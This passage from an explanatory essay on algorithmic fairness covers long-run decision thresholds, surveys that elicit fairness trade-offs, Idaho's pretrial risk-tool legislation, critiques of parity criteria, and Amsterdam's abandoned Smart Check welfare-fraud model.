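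They also simulated the model with the COMPAS data, where the decision is detention and α is the rate of reoffending. When they assumed that detention makes people more likely to reoffend, a higher cutoff led to less reoffending in 99 percent of the simulations where the rate settled. When they assumed the opposite, a lower cutoff led to less reoffending in all the simulations where the rate settled. Under this second assumption, the rate kept oscillating in 29 percent of simulations. The researchers chose these effects rather than estimating them, so the simulations don't measure the effect of detention in Broward County. But they show that a court needs to know whether detention increases or reduces later crime to choose the best long-run cutoff.

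Zhang and colleagues find that making it easier for people to become or stay qualified, whether the institution has accepted or rejected them, always raises the long-run share who are qualified. For a lender, this could mean training borrowers. Such help doesn't require a choice between fairness criteria, though it costs money.

### The price of fairness over time

In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) ask whether a constraint that lowers utility at first can make up for the loss later. Their constraint limits the gap between two groups' average scores after the decisions have taken effect. They define the price of fairness as the largest share of utility that the constraint can remove in any population. In a single round, this price approaches 100 percent as the permitted gap approaches zero, even if the two groups start with almost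 identical scores. This is a worst case, and the losses in real programmes may be far smaller.

Over many rounds, the price can fall to nearly zero. Some borrowers are unprofitable now, but their scores would rise on average if they received loans. A bank that lends to them loses money at first, then earns money once they become reliable. If the bank continues for long enough, the early losses become a negligible share of its total return. The gap between groups also shrinks as members of both approach the highest possible score.

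In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, this investment policy earned more than a policy that maximized profit in each round and more than two policies that constrained the gap between the groups. It also reduced that gap. Jabbari and Wang conclude that much of the conflict between fairness and utility comes from looking only at the short term.

Their result supports considering long-run effects more than it supports equalizing rates between groups. Under the simplest form of the investment policy, the bank lends to everyone whose score is expected to rise, whichever group they belong to. This is still a single threshold, but it is lower than the one a bank would choose if it considered only the next loan. The policy does not require equal approval rates or equal error rates, so the result does not show that the losses from those constraints become small over time.

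The proofs also rely on strong assumptions. One version assumes that each success reduces a borrower's chance of failing next time by at least two thirds. Another assumes that the bank can observe several loans before it updates a borrower's score. The policy never helps people whose scores would fall if they borrowed, so the permitted gap has to be large enough to allow for them.

The result also gives later rounds the same weight as earlier ones. Suppose a borrower costs the bank 1 unit in each of the first ten rounds and earns it 1 unit in every later round. If each round counts for 95 percent as much as the one before, lending to this person is worth about 4 units. At 90 percent, it loses the bank about 3 units. Lending also competes with other uses of the money, and Jabbari and Wang acknowledge that their model omits limited resources. A college with 700 places cannot admit everyone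 who would improve, so it still has to decide whose improvement matters most.

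## Who chooses the objective

Someone has to decide what a utility function counts and how much weight each thing gets. One proposal is to ask people what they value and build the function from their answers. Another is for legislators to set a fairness criterion that every algorithm must meet. Some critics think both proposals view the problem too narrowly.

### Asking people about trade-offs

In the United States, people who miss a court date can end up in jail, and some miss it because they cannot get there. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) consider a public defender's office that can pay for a limited number of rides. To get as many clients as possible to court, the office would give rides to those whose chance of attending rises most per dollar spent. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheaper.

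The researchers estimated the effect in Santa Clara County, California, from 22,283 cases. They assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and that everyone who gets one attends. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse than white clients. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

An office that dislikes this gap can include it in the objective. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues define the utility of a policy as

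average value of the outcomes − Σ λ(g) × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|,

where the sum covers all the groups and λ(g) is the weight on group g's gap. The first term can reflect people's circumstances. For example, attending court could count for more if a client often encounters the police, because a missed date is then more likely to lead to jail.

A computer can find the best policy quickly because the penalty is an absolute value. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions, it took one or two seconds. A squared penalty would be harder, and the researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard for arbitrary utility functions, so no known method is fast in every case. But choosing the absolute value is also a value judgement, because it treats narrowing a gap from $10 to $9 as worth as much as closing a gap of $1. Someone who would tolerate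 small gaps but not large ones would prefer the squared penalty.

The researchers surveyed 136 Americans, a sample that matched the census by sex, age and ethnicity, to learn which trade-offs people want. Respondents read about an imaginary place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse. They then chose how to balance total attendance against the share of rides given to Black clients.

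The vast majority gave up some attendance to provide more rides to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black clients about half the rides on average, but opinions varied widely within each party. Democrats more often wanted Black clients to get more than half. The formula above cannot represent that preference, because its penalty is smallest at parity. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that a policymaker could set a different target for each group instead.

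### Whose answers count

The survey is good evidence that many Americans care about distribution as well as totals, but it would be a poor basis for policy in Santa Clara. The respondents had no stake in the imaginary rides, and a sample of 136 that matches the census includes only about 18 Black people. The method requires a single set of preferences, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say they adopt those of a social planner rather than arbitrating between people who want different things.

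Somebody therefore has to combine many answers into one. In the invented population, the single threshold leaves a gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups' detention rates. Releasing ten people in A with a risk of 0.6 closes one point of that gap and loses 1 unit of utility, the smallest possible loss. A court with a λ below 1 unit per point should keep the single threshold, and a court with a λ above 1 should move all the way to demographic parity. Suppose the court consults three people, whose values of λ are 0, 0.5 and 4. The mean is 1.5, which leads to parity and 400 detentions. The median is 0.5, which leads to the single threshold and 700 detentions. Choosing between the mean and the median is another choice about fairness, and it can't be made from the three values alone.

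A majority may also prefer a policy that burdens other people. If most voters in a county belong to a group that courts rarely detain, they might want a low cutoff for everyone else. A court that optimized for this preference would jail more of the minority. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished people's preferences about their own lives from "external" preferences about how others should fare. He argued that utilitarians should not count external preferences, because counting them makes a person's welfare depend on how much others like that person. But the generous answers in the ride survey are external preferences too. A court that wants to count these and ignore hostile ones needs another principle, such as a right that no majority can override.

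Surveys can avoid this problem by asking people about themselves. Narayanan describes one by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded that even short stays in jail do grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. In the invented population, the court would release everyone if the detention cost were above 0.6. The false positive rate would then be zero in both groups, and the court would not have to choose between fairness criteria.

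Narayanan doubts that institutions can state their values in advance. He draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators learn how much they value freedom relative to security only by choosing between particular policies. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues partly meet this objection by proposing to show policymakers pairs of options and infer λ from their choices. But if Lindblom was right, a λ inferred for rides at one budget may not apply at another budget, let alone to detention.

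### Writing a criterion into law

Unlike survey respondents, a legislature can write a fairness criterion into law. As introduced in February 2019, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have banned pretrial risk algorithms until tests showed them to be "free of bias." An algorithm would have had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people in protected classes and everyone else, with a balanced rate of error between the two groups.

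This definition has at least two readings. If it requires both predictive parity and error-rate parity, Chouldechova's equation rules out nearly every useful tool when base rates differ between groups. If both halves refer to the overall share of correct predictions, they state the same requirement twice, and a tool could meet it while wrongly flagging far more people in one group. The requirement also covered every class protected by state or federal law, so a tool would have had to pass tests for more than race.

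The bill passed, but without this requirement. Its chief sponsor, Greg Chaney, said that a House committee removed it after getting "bogged down" in how to validate a tool as unbiased, according to MuckRock's *Idaho transparency bill would increase public access to pretrial risk tools*. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* reports that opponents had asked whether strict rules on bias would obstruct reforms that rely on risk tools, which some advocates see as one of the few ways to reduce jail populations. The original bill would have restricted algorithms without requiring judges to pass the same test.

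The version that the Idaho Legislature enacted lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate a tool. It also lets defendants see the data and calculations behind their own scores, and it bars developers from withholding these records as trade secrets. An auditor would need such access to catch an official who discards information about a favoured group. The Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* still contained these rules in 2026. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *In Re* (2024), the state's courts may consider only approved pretrial tools since January 2025.

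The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 limits group-specific thresholds more directly. It forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that followed the test researchers of the 1970s in valuing successes from one group more highly therefore could not set separate cutoffs on a hiring test to reflect those values. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for parity between protected groups is illegal in some American contexts. Some of their examples use parity between neighbourhoods instead.

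Disparate-impact law pushes institutions in the other direction, because a practice can be illegal if it has much worse results for one group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but can still lose if it refuses an alternative that serves its purpose with less disparity. This rule is closer to a ban on Pareto-dominated policies than to a parity requirement.

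In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact provisions in its rules for recipients of federal funds. Neither step repealed the 1991 Act, which also lets workers sue over disparate impact. So American institutions face less federal pressure to reduce disparities, but the limits on separate cutoffs remain.

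### Changing more than the decision rule

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green argues that the impossibility theorems constrain only reformers who limit themselves to the decision rule. A government can also address the reasons base rates differ, or make the decision less harmful.

Suppose a support programme halved the risk of everyone with a risk of 0.6 in the invented population. The court would then detain nobody, although the theorem about scores would still apply because base rates would still differ, at 26 percent in A and 20 percent in B. By the court's weights, the total harm from crime and detention would fall from 600 units to 460, before counting the cost of the programme. But released people would commit 460 crimes instead of 250, because the 700 people the court used to detain would be free. Potential victims could reasonably object, so the court would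 still have to weigh their safety against other people's liberty.

Fazelpour and Lipton, in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), explain why parity criteria can direct attention to the wrong reforms. They compare these criteria to "ideal theory", in which political philosophers describe a just world and then treat any departure from it as an injustice to reduce. But similar departures can have different causes. White students may be underrepresented relative to East Asian students and overrepresented relative to Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but only the second reflects a history of discrimination against the underrepresented group.

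Ignoring causes can also produce remedies that harm some of the people they are meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an algorithm for graduate admissions in computer science that had to admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. It did so by favouring applicants in subfields that already attracted more women, such as human-computer interaction. This left women who applied to study machine learning, which attracted fewer women, worse off.

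Fazelpour and Lipton read the impossibility theorems as a sign that the world is not ideal. A decision maker controls only its predictions, and these cannot remove every disparity that an unjust society has produced. This reading is helpful for arrests, but the theorems do not depend on injustice and apply equally to a disease that is more common in women for purely biological reasons. Fazelpour and Lipton also accept that someone who cannot remove every disparity needs a basis for deciding which to address.

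Narayanan thinks the objective has to be chosen on political grounds. His example is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016, which the company said it based on cost and efficiency. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Researchers can define fairness in a way that makes almost any gap acceptable, but they have no special authority to decide how much of the country's past injustice Amazon should remedy. Narayanan wants the public to debate such questions, and expects fierce resistance to any criterion that most people reject. Public debate gives the decision more legitimacy than a researcher's choice of λ, but it leaves minorities exposed to the majority's preferences.

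He also argues that institutions can matter more than an algorithm's statistics. When Kentucky introduced risk assessment, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Equalizing the tool's error rates would not have addressed that difference. People whom an agency wrongly accuses of fraud may benefit more from an explanation and a chance to appeal than from parity. Agencies often resist these protections because they require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate.

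A judge who agrees with all of this must still release or detain the next defendant, and either choice implies a view about how risk compares with the harm of detention. Wider reforms can make that decision rarer or less damaging, but until they do, somebody needs a rule for making it. This is a good reply to anyone who offers reform as a substitute for choosing an objective, but it does not favour a single threshold over parity or show that the current cutoff is right.

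### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to make these choices carefully. In 2019, it began developing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives their account, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis.

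The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Investigations can involve requests for bank statements, delayed payments and unannounced home visits, and more than half find no wrongdoing. The model used 15 characteristics, none of them gender, nationality or age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been worth investigating. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

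The city chose as its fairness criterion what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive *share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The false positive rate instead divides by only those not worth investigating. The first version of the model produced these results, with the last line calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
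| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Worth investigating, among everyone | 47% | 60% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, and the false positive share measures that burden on a whole community better than the false positive rate does. But the false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people not worth investigating, so equalizing it across groups means a higher false positive rate for the group with proportionally fewer such people. With the base rates in the table, innocent non-Dutch applicants would be about 31 percent more likely to be investigated than innocent Dutch applicants.

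The city reweighted the training data to reduce the gap. Applications worth investigating counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. Other applications were weighted the opposite way. This almost equalized the false positive shares, but the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew, as Chouldechova's equation would suggest. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, also grew.

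In 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Some of the reversal could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of everyone, a gap at least this large between men and women would arise by chance about one time in ten. The city ended the pilot that November, after spending roughly €500,000.

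Officials had consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, which it thought affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also considered the model disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Advocates wanted the city to deal with living costs, constant paperwork and its distrust of recipients. The elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month the city had set for its launch, and had no vote on it.

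A survey like the one about rides would not have resolved this disagreement, because asking council members to trade detected errors against a gap between nationalities would have assumed that some version of the model was acceptable, which they denied. A legal criterion would have helped only if it measured performance on live applications, because the model had passed the city's own test before the pilot. The council's objections concerned how the city treats everyone on welfare, so they fit Green's and Narayanan's arguments much better.

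The city still had to decide whom to investigate, and it went back to having caseworkers choose. Its own analysis had found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the reporters that returning to this process was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

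Instead of relying on caseworkers or the model, the city could choose which applications to investigate by lottery. Honest applicants would then have the same chance of investigation whatever their nationality or sex. But if 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, about 97 of every 100 investigations would find no fraud, so the city would have to investigate many more honest people to catch the same number of dishonest ones. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home, which gave every group a false positive rate of 100 percent.
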